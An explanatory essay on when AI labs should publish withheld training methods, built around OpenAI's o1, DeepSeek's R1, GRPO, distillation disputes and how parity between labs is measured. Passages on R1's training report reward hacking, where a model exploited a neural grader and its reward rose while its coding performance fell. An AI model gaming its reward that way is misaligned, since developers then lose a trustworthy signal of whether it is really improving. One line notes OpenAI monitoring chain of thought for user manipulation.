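# Publishing Withheld AI Training Methods After Competitors Catch Up

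## What laboratories withhold, and the case for publishing once rivals catch up

AI laboratories publish some of what they learn about training models and withhold the rest. Keeping a method secret can lose its value when a competitor builds a model with the same ability or releases one for anyone to download, and the laboratory then has to decide whether secrecy still serves a purpose. The best-known case is OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI withheld the training method in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind its comparable R1 model the following January.

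The usual defence of publishing a withheld method once rivals have caught up is that publication no longer changes anything. This is plausible, and probably right for some releases, but it rests on assumptions about what competitors know and who else would read the paper. Anyone making or judging such a decision can check both assumptions.

### What a recipe contains

A recipe is the knowledge needed to train a model with a given capability: the algorithm, the architecture (how the parts of the network fit together), the data preparation, the settings, and what the team tried without success. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from the company that makes the Claude models, lists training data, computation and improved algorithms as the main ingredients of progress. A recipe does not include the chips, so someone who reads one still has to pay for the computation.

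For a model that learns to solve mathematics problems by trial and error, the recipe would cover how training adjusts the model after a right or wrong answer, where the problems came from, how the team removed faulty answer keys, how many attempts the model makes at each problem, and how long an attempt may run. It would also cover the variants that the team abandoned. Papers often leave these out, and they can be expensive to rediscover because each one may take a training run to rule out.

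Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are different from the recipe used to train it. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run and modify the model without knowing the recipe. The training problems, settings and failed runs cannot simply be read off the weights.

The text a model writes for its users is even further removed from the training method, but training another model on that text, which is called distillation, can still transfer capability. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic is an interested party, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the other models improved.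 But a company that distills Claude does not need to find out how Anthropic trained it.

Some of a training recipe is never written down. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that laboratories hiring top researchers pay for judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments, as well as the technical knowledge in papers or code. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) notes that researchers also often leave out the models, data and source code needed for a straightforward replication. "Publishing the recipe" can therefore mean anything from releasing a two-page sketch of an algorithm to releasing everything needed to reproduce the work.

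### Why laboratories keep recipes back

The most obvious reason to withhold a method is that it is worth money if competitors lack it. Google has particular cause to remember this. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* points out that Google developed the transformer, the network design behind most of today's AI tools, but was late to capitalize on it.

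Some laboratories also worry about speeding up the whole field. Anthropic defines capabilities research as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, including making language models more efficient and improving algorithms for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish such work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It worries that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or states deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, wrote a formal secrecy policy out of a similar concern.

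Misuse is another concern, since someone could use a published method to train a model for fraud, cyberattacks or worse. Google said in 2019, in a passage that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote, that it reviews research for potential abuse before sharing it. One factor it listed was "uniqueness", which presumably covers whether others already have the method.

Laboratories also leave plenty of work unpublished for more mundane reasons. The forum essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, which draws on conversations with current and former laboratory staff, mentions the effort of writing a good paper and the wish to avoid bad publicity. These reasons apply to training methods too, so a laboratory's silence about a method is weak evidence that it thinks the method is dangerous, or even valuable.

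The commercial reason for secrecy and the worry about speeding up other laboratories both seem to stop applying once rivals catch up. Secrecy protects no lead over a company that already has the method, and publishing it cannot speed up laboratories that already use it. But both reasons may still apply when only some rivals have caught up, because a laboratory matched by one of its five competitors still leads the other four.

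Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to a product. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. This precedent only partly applies to publishing training methods, because customers who use a model see its outputs but learn little about how it was trained.

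Whittlestone and Ovadya write that the likelihood of misuse depends on whether malicious actors are paying attention, what skills and resources they need to deploy the capability, and whether it is worth their effort. A rival laboratory's success does little to change the skills and resources needed by a criminal group that could never have worked out the method itself. The case for secrecy does weaken as defenders prepare. Delay can give them time to do so, as it commonly does in computer security, where researchers give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. On this view, the right moment to publish depends on how ready the defenders are, which a competitor's benchmark score doesn't measure.

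### Two publication policies, and whether they still stand

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers. Researchers also needed several approvals to publish. According to Investing.com's summary, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), three former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or make Google's Gemini model look bad. Sherwood News adds that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is hard to explain as protecting a trade secret. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

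The motives in these accounts are mainly competitive and reputational. The embargo reportedly lasts six months whether or not anyone has caught up, so DeepMind does not need to judge what its rivals know. But six months may be too short if a rival is still far behind when the embargo ends, or too long if a rival publishes first. For example, R1 came out only about four months after o1.

The embargo probably still applies, though DeepMind has not confirmed this publicly. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, returned to the rules in August 2026 and did not report that they had ended. According to figures she cites from Zeki Data, which tracks the AI workforce, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers suggest that the tighter publication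 rules may have made the laboratory less attractive. The evidence for this is thin, because much else changed over those three years, and the current and former staff who spoke to Nolan about the recent departures attributed them to rivals' cash offers, the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic, low morale and frustration over Google's place in the race.

Google DeepMind still publishes research. Its *Publications* page has entries from August and September 2026 on visual intelligence, economic policy and security flaws in model architectures, but the page does not show what the company withheld.

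Anthropic's position also appears unchanged. Its 2023 statement was still on its website in late July 2026, with the sentence about capabilities research intact, and the company does not seem to have replaced it. Anthropic's research page that month described teams working on alignment, interpretability, economic effects, societal impacts and the security implications of frontier models. This fits a policy of publishing in those areas and saying little about how to make models stronger.

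The line between safety and capabilities research is less clear in practice than in the policy. Anthropic puts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, in a separate category called "alignment capabilities" and counts it as safety research. The technique also helped turn language models into commercially successful chatbots, so a laboratory that publishes freely on safety will sometimes publish part of the method for making models more capable. Anthropic's stated reason for secrecy in 2023 was concern about the pace of the field. As a seller of some of the strongest models available, it would now have commercial reasons for secrecy even if that concern had gone, and outsiders cannot tell from its silence which motive explains it.

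### The simple argument for publishing

Reduced to its steps, the case for releasing a recipe late runs as follows.

1. Rivals have the capability.
2. So they have the knowledge needed to produce it.
3. So publishing that knowledge changes nothing.

Whittlestone and Ovadya give an older, related argument as one reason to doubt that restricted release works. If the motivation to develop a technology is strong enough, they argue, another group will probably develop it and release it anyway. The argument depends on that release, because a competitor that develops a method and keeps it secret doesn't help anyone outside its own organization.

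The argument's first weak step is to infer that a rival with the same capability also knows the method behind it. A rival can match a model's scores by distilling its outputs, building on weights that someone else has released, stealing files, or using far more computing power on a cruder method. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) warned against explaining Chinese progress by any single route. She called distillation a clear boost but said that several other factors mattered at least as much, including genuine innovation by Chinese scientists. She also listed cyber intrusions and insiders as ways for secrets to leave American companies. Only some of these routes give the rival the original training method, and whether it has that method cannot be determined from a benchmark score.

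The inference is still somewhat reasonable for the leading laboratories, because knowledge moves between them without publication. A former OpenAI employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Researchers also often change employers. Zeki found that of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If one large American laboratory has used a method for a year, the others probably know something about it, but this is a guess about typical cases, and any particular case would still need checking.

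That traffic hardly affects the argument's other weakness, which is that "rivals" are not everyone. After DeepSeek's releases in early 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology and policy, that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make frontier or near-frontier models. The number is surely higher now, but even five times as many would be tiny compared with the number of people who can read a paper, including university groups, start-ups, small states and criminals. Many of these are weaker actors, meaning groups with less computing power, money or expertise than the leading laboratories, whatever their intentions. Step 3 holds for them only if they too already have the knowledge, and step 1 has no bearing on whether they do.

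### Four kinds of parity, and counterfactual impact

Much of the trouble comes from the phrase "caught up", which can describe at least four situations.

| Kind of parity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability parity | A rival's model performs about as well on the tasks that matter. | Two companies' models solve about the same share of a set of competition mathematics problems. |
| Method parity | A rival knows a recipe equivalent to the withheld one. | The second company's researchers worked out a similar algorithm themselves and could repeat the training from scratch. |
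| Cost parity | A rival can reach the capability for about the same money and computing power. | The second company's training run uses roughly as many chip-hours as the first company's, and not ten times as many. |
| Public parity | An equivalent recipe is already open to everyone. | A third group has put a working algorithm, its settings and its data online for anyone to download. |

Capability parity is the easiest kind to observe but proves the least, because it does not establish method parity, for the reasons above. Method parity does not guarantee cost parity, because a company may fully understand an approach and still waste most of its computing budget on details the first company resolved long ago. Several companies can also have all three kinds of parity while the public knows nothing about the methods. The simple argument starts from capability parity, but its conclusion requires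 something close to public parity.

A decision-maker wants to know the counterfactual impact of publication, which is the difference between what happens if the laboratory publishes the recipe and what would happen if it didn't. If a laboratory publishes in March what a university group would have published in equal detail in June, the impact is whatever follows from people having the recipe three months sooner. The impact can be close to zero even for a very important method, and it can be large long after the first rival has caught up if no one else was going to publish the method.

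## How the recipe for reasoning models became public

The recipe for reasoning models became public in pieces over almost two years. DeepSeek published one of the main pieces, the training algorithm, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, so that part was never OpenAI's secret.

### DeepSeek's algorithm, February 2024

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a small language model for mathematics, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Much of the work went into collecting 120 billion tokens, or word fragments, of mathematical text from the web. The team then trained the model further with a new reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

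GRPO simplifies an older algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In both, the model attempts a problem, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The raw reward is a poor guide because almost any attempt at an easy problem succeeds. PPO therefore trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. The critic is typically as large as the model itself, so training it takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO drops the critic and instead compares each attempt's reward with the average from a group of attempts at the same problem.

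The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread.

Suppose the model makes four attempts, and an automatic check gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the attempts differ from it by +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each squared difference is 0.25, so their average is also 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.5. Dividing the differences by 0.5 gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the first and fourth attempts more likely and the other two less likely.

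If only the first attempt had been right, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer would have an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. When all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a later study of training on mathematics, uses a variant that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt.

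GRPO also limits how much a single batch of attempts can change the model. It multiplies each attempt's advantage by the ratio of the attempt's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that produced it. Training gains nothing further from moving this ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, for example, there would be no added benefit to making a right answer more than 1.2 times as likely. A separate penalty, weighted by a number β, grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy.

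With this algorithm, Shao and colleagues raised their model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, and its score on a set of grade-school problems from 82.9% to 88.2%. These were solid gains for a small model, but much smaller than the jump OpenAI reported seven months later. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, DeepSeekMath's reinforcement learning used 144,000 prompts and a trained reward model, a neural network that grades the attempts. R1-Zero, the first of the two R1 models, was later trained without such a network.

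### What OpenAI disclosed with o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved 12%. o1 did better because it writes a long chain of thought, or intermediate text, before its answer.

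OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about the direction of the work. It wrote that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, in a "highly data-efficient" process. Two charts showed accuracy on the AIME rising with more computing power, one for training and one for the time the model spends on each answer. The computing axis was logarithmic, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation. OpenAI also described what the model had learned to do, such as catching its mistakes and trying another approach when one failed. It published o1-preview's chains of thought for several difficult problems.

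It did not disclose the algorithm, how it rewarded attempts, where the training problems came from, what the training cost, or which approaches had failed. By the definition used so far, it had published the capability and a sentence or two of the recipe.

OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from its customers, who saw a summary written by a model. It wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating users. This meant not training the chain of thought to follow company policy, and OpenAI did not want to show users such unaligned text. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison (2024) took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on the reasoning it had paid to develop. He was unhappy that developers would pay for reasoning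 tokens they could not see.

His reading seems right. A competitor would learn little about rewards or training settings from a chain of thought, but thousands of them would make good material for distillation.

### What outsiders guessed

Willison expected other laboratories, including those that release their weights, to start replicating some of the results. They had several candidate methods. One was to train a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution and not only the final answer. OpenAI researchers had published work on this in 2023. Another was tree search, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to explore possible moves in Go, with steps of reasoning in place of moves. A simpler option was reinforcement learning on final answers.

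The o1 post pointed to reinforcement learning but didn't explain the rest of the method. OpenAI had also reported that o1's AIME score rose to 93% when a "learned scoring function" chose among 1,000 attempts at each problem. OpenAI mentioned this function only as a way to select answers after training, but a reader could easily have concluded that a trained grader was central to the method.

Before the end of 2024, the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that anyone could download. DeepSeek later measured it at 50% on the 2024 AIME. OpenAI had reported 44.6% for o1-preview, the version it first sold, and 74.4% for the full o1. On this exam, an open model was level with o1-preview within months but still far behind the full o1.

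### R1-Zero, step by step

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), that described how the company had trained two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, was an experiment to see how far reinforcement learning could go by itself. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. A base model has learned to continue text but has had no further training as an assistant.

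The training then repeated these steps.

1. The model receives a problem inside a short template, which asks it to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers.
2. It makes a group of attempts.
3. A program checks each attempt. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming it runs the code on prepared tests. A second, smaller rule rewards the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers.
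4. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and adjusts the model.

This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The team left strategies, such as checking one's work, out of the template because it wanted to see what the model would develop without instruction. The team also chose not to use a neural network as a grader, because in large-scale training a model can learn to exploit such a network's errors, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining the grader would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

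Guo and colleagues describe R1-Zero as learning "without any supervised data", meaning that they gave the model no worked solutions to imitate. Training still required someone to collect problems with known answers or tests.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over thousands of training steps. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to go back over earlier steps and try alternatives. When the team took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the score reached 86.7%, above the 83.3% OpenAI had reported for o1 by the same method. R1-Zero was weaker at programming. Its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, was 1,444, compared with the 1,843 the paper lists for the September version of o1. Its responses were also unpleasant to read, and it mixed languages within a single answer.

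### The four stages of R1

R1 was DeepSeek's attempt to fix those faults and to produce a model that people would want to use. It took four stages.

1. **Cold start.** The team collected thousands of long worked solutions and trained DeepSeek-V3-Base to imitate them. Some came from prompting models for detailed answers with reflection and checking, and others from R1-Zero's own outputs, which human annotators cleaned up. Each solution ended with a readable summary.
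2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This repeated R1-Zero's training from the new starting point, with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but the team kept it because people prefer readable text.
3. **Supervised training on selected answers.** The model from the second stage wrote several answers to each problem and the team kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, factual questions and translation. It then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained that on the combined set, so the second-stage model served mainly to produce data.
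4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** Mathematics, code and logic kept their rule-based rewards. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, the team used neural reward models trained on human preferences.

The last stage of R1's training used neural reward models, which the team had rejected for R1-Zero. Rule-based rewards work only where a program can recognize a right answer, so a laboratory that wants to build a general assistant needs another way to grade other tasks.

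The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for the December version of o1, and the two were also close on competitive programming. R1 trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and on short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's figures from OpenAI's reports because researchers in mainland China had trouble accessing the model. DeepSeek's claim of "comparable" performance holds for mathematics and competitive programming but is less exact elsewhere.

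DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero along with six smaller models, which it had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from stage three. It also compared this distillation with its own recipe. At 32 billion parameters, R1's outputs were more useful than the recipe. A Qwen model of that size reached 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs reached 72.6%.

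### The methods that DeepSeek abandoned

The paper also gives about a page to failed experiments. Guo and colleagues tried both of the more elaborate methods that outsiders had considered.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper describes three problems with process reward models. First, it is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a given step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labelling does not scale. Third, using a neural network as the grader invites reward hacking. According to the paper, such a model could still help rank finished answers or guide a search, but the benefit was small compared with the extra computation.

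For tree search, the team had the model mark the separate steps of its reasoning so that a search could branch at each one. A second network, the value model, estimated which branches were promising. The team trained both networks on the answers the search found, then repeated the process. This method works for Go, where each position allows a limited number of moves, but a text has vastly more possible continuations. Limiting the branches left the search stuck on mediocre solutions, and the value model was hard to train well enough to guide the search.

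The team added that its failures did not prove either approach unworkable. Even so, a laboratory planning to spend its computing budget on tree search would have had good reason to reconsider in January 2025. It would also have learned that rule-based rewards on final answers were enough to achieve most of o1's performance, a fact OpenAI had not disclosed.

### What OpenAI disclosed after R1

OpenAI responded within days. In late January 2025 Mark Chen, its chief research officer, wrote on X that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had used on its way to o1. He did not say which ones. His statement is unusually good evidence that DeepSeek had partly matched OpenAI's methods, because he knew the withheld recipe and had little to gain by flattering a competitor. He also revealed to every other laboratory that R1's recipe resembled o1's. Reuters' *OpenAI claims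 China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling U.S. models* (2026) reports a later OpenAI memo accusing DeepSeek's employees of collecting the outputs of American models for distillation. DeepSeek could have found the ideas independently and also distilled American models.

In February 2025 OpenAI began showing users a fuller chain of thought for o3-mini, a small reasoning model it had just released. But a processing step still edited the text before users saw it, so the raw version, which would be the most useful for distillation, stayed hidden.

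The same month, OpenAI published a paper on competitive programming that included some information about its methods. The company had used o1 to build a special system for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem, then used hand-designed rules and a scoring function to choose 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, compared with 156 if the submissions had been chosen at random. OpenAI reported in the paper that o3, a later model trained with more reinforcement learning, reached the gold-medal level without a hand-designed strategy. Other laboratories could infer that general training was a better use of effort than elaborate selection rules, but OpenAI still did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the settings.

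OpenAI disclosed the most in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, two reasoning models with downloadable weights. In the model card, OpenAI described their architecture and said it had trained them with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those behind o3. Users could read the raw chain of thought. But OpenAI did not release the training data or explain the techniques in enough detail for anyone to repeat them, so a start-up looking for a training method would still have had to turn to DeepSeek's paper.

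OpenAI has kept the original policy for its main products. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, the company reported that in July 2026 it had stopped a large-scale attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models. It was thus still protecting the chain of thought a year and a half after DeepSeek published a method for producing one.

### DeepSeek's own late disclosure

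DeepSeek also withheld some details. The first version of its R1 paper described the training stages and rewards but left out the learning rate and batch size for reinforcement learning, the number of problems and the cost. DeepSeek did not release its training code or full data. Anyone following the paper had to find the missing settings by experiment.

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, and on 4 January 2026 DeepSeek replaced the original preprint with a new version, reportedly expanding it from 22 pages to 86. Much of the added detail seems to have already appeared in the *Nature* version's supplementary material. If so, those details came out about eight months after the outline, rather than about a year. The two preprints differ mainly in the following ways.

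| Part of the recipe | First version, January 2025 | Revised version, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for stage three | About 600,000 on reasoning and 200,000 on other work | 395,285 on mathematics, 211,129 on code, 10,124 on science and engineering, 10,395 on logic, 177,812 general |
| Reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model | More than 10,000 steps | Learning rate of 0.000002; 32 problems per step with 16 attempts at each; a new reference copy every 400 steps |
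| Supervised training | Two passes through the data | Two to three passes, with the learning rate, batch size and maximum length |
| Distillation | Names of the starting models | A learning rate for each of the six models |
| Cost | Not given | 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 |

DeepSeek's cost figure of $294,000 for R1 covers only the final training runs and the preparation of data. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours. R1 took another 41,000 and data preparation 5,000, and DeepSeek priced them all at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure leaves out the team's earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on other chips. It also leaves out the training of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1 was built on, so a laboratory without a strong base model could not reproduce R1's abilities for that amount.

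The revised version also includes more about what went wrong. When Guo and colleagues trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces problems fell. The first version had given reward hacking as a reason for avoiding neural graders, and the revision added a measured example from the team's own work. They also tested the language reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding the reward kept mathematics scores steady but slightly lowered programming scores.

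An added passage shows that at least some of the human-sounding manner of R1's reasoning was a design decision. For the general examples in stage three, the team asked a model to write its reasoning in short paragraphs and a conversational tone, without technical formatting, and human annotators checked the results. Reinforcement learning also produced some changes without such guidance. In R1-Zero, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training, and "wait" was almost absent early on but rose sharply after step 8,000.

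It is hard to judge how much this second disclosure changed for other laboratories. Several groups had already found workable settings while reproducing parts of R1 from the first version. A newcomer would benefit more, since 16 attempts at each of 32 problems is a much better starting point than no settings at all. The largest remaining gap was the problems themselves and the work of checking their answer keys.

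### Whether the o1 post gave the idea away

In June 2026 a public dispute arose over whether OpenAI had given the idea away in its o1 post. The documents support a limited version of this claim. Guo and colleagues credit o1 as the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, and they use it as their main comparison. By September 2024 OpenAI had said publicly that reinforcement learning on the chain of thought worked, that it kept improving with more computation, and that it used data efficiently. This information helps a team decide how to use its chips, because an approach is much easier to fund once a competitor has shown that it works.

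However, DeepSeek cannot have got GRPO from the post, because it had already published the method. OpenAI also did not mention rule-based rewards or suggest that a base model could learn to reason without worked solutions. DeepSeek's abandoned attempts to use process rewards and tree search suggest that its researchers had not learned from OpenAI which method to use. But the team dates those attempts only to "the early stages" of the project, so some may have come before o1, which weakens this evidence.

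R1's list of contributors is better evidence of how close DeepSeek already was. At least eight of the eleven people who wrote DeepSeekMath were core contributors to R1. They had been using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning since at least February 2024, and would probably have tried longer runs with automatic checks at some point even if OpenAI had announced nothing. The o1 post most likely brought R1 forward, perhaps by months, though only DeepSeek's internal records could show by how much.

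## Checking whether rivals have really caught up

A lab considering publishing a withheld training method can check whether its rivals have caught up by asking four questions, one for each kind of parity.

1. Does the rival's model perform as well on tasks beyond the headline benchmarks?
2. Does the rival know an equivalent method?
3. Could the rival reach the same result at a similar cost?
4. Is that knowledge public, or do only a few organizations hold it?

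### Performance beyond the headline benchmarks

Benchmark scores are good evidence when someone other than the developer ran the tests, tested every model under the same conditions, and used problems that were not in the models' training data. The last condition made a large difference for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with downloadable weights in June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's capability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran its own tests. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 91.4% on public graduate-level science questions and 98.6% on public competition mathematics problems, compared with 90.9% and 97.1% for Opus 4.8.

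The gap was wider on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The standard errors were 4 to 4.5 points, too small to explain a 19-point gap. GLM-5.2 may have come closer to Opus 4.8 on public tests because its developers tuned it for well-known tests, or because some of the problems may have been in its training data. Both models also scored above 97% on the mathematics set, which left little room for a difference to show.

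Testing can also understate a rival's capabilities. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. An evaluator who didn't use the prompt could have reported a gap that was partly due to leaving it out.

Average scores can also hide differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 98%. A test of single steps would barely distinguish them. On a 100-step job that fails if any step is wrong, the first model would succeed about 37% of the time and the second about 13%. Real models can correct some of their errors, so the difference would be smaller, but long tasks still tend to reveal weaknesses that don't show up in short ones.

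The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats the long simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a stall could come from either poor hacking skills or trouble sustaining a long plan.

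DeepSeek's R1 had a similar weakness. It matched o1 on competition mathematics, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, found that it had not caught up there. An evaluator should therefore choose tasks that match the reason for secrecy. If a laboratory withheld a method because it feared cyberattacks, a rival's mathematics scores are of little use.

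### How far open models trail closed ones

Several organizations have estimated the general gap between open models, whose weights can be downloaded, and the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag between the two dates was four months.

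That method sets a low bar for catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results to see how much the scores might vary, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When it required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
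| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Cyber tasks, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General capability, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |

These figures don't establish a clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag grew by a month while AISI's shrank, and a later entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI's gaps in index points, 7 in the 2025 analysis and 8 in 2026, can't be compared directly because the scale changed. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were about seven points apart in the 2025 analysis but are less than three points apart in the 2026 data.

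The true lag may be longer than Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that closed labs do not always release their strongest models. When R1 matched o1 in January 2025, OpenAI had already announced o3, which it released in April.

None of these averages measures how long a rival takes to learn one method. A model's score reflects its data, its size and its developer's spending as well as the training algorithm, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lag for a single method can also be far from the average. DeepSeek published GRPO before OpenAI announced o1, so the lag for that method was negative. The lag for another, such as a way of checking answer keys, could be years.

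The averages also leave out closed rivals, which may have had the method all along without publishing anything about it.

### Whether the rival knows the method

The best evidence that a rival has matched a withheld method is a description clear enough for others to follow, which someone with no stake in the result has used successfully. A statement from someone who knows the withheld method is also valuable. For example, OpenAI's Mark Chen said that DeepSeek had independently found some of o1's core ideas. Staff moves are weaker evidence, because a researcher who joins a rival may never have worked on the method.

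Distillation makes it hard to tell whether a rival has really caught up, as the dispute over R1 showed. Within days of R1's release, David Sacks, the White House's newly appointed AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe it. Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* that OpenAI also declined to give details. She added that o1's visible answers might have been enough to help train a rival even though OpenAI hid the chain of thought, and that OpenAI would struggle to prove what had happened without DeepSeek's internal data.

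DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledged that the base model was trained on web data and so would have taken in AI-generated text already there. *Nature* released the peer-review file containing their replies with the R1 paper in September 2025.

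This denial is fairly narrow because it concerns reasoning examples from one company. DeepSeek has also not published the training data that would let others check it. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* criticizes the *Nature* article because its data is opaque and the work is hard to reproduce.

Two researchers nevertheless found the denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that it was as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, reviewed the paper. He could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but based on other laboratories' replication attempts, he thought the recipe was probably good enough without them.

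Tunstall's argument is more useful for checking parity. Outsiders may never establish what DeepSeek did in 2024, but they can test whether its published method works without OpenAI's outputs. A clean test would start from a base model whose training text predates o1, so it could not contain o1's answers. If the method still produced strong reasoning, DeepSeek had a method that worked, whether or not it had also copied answers.

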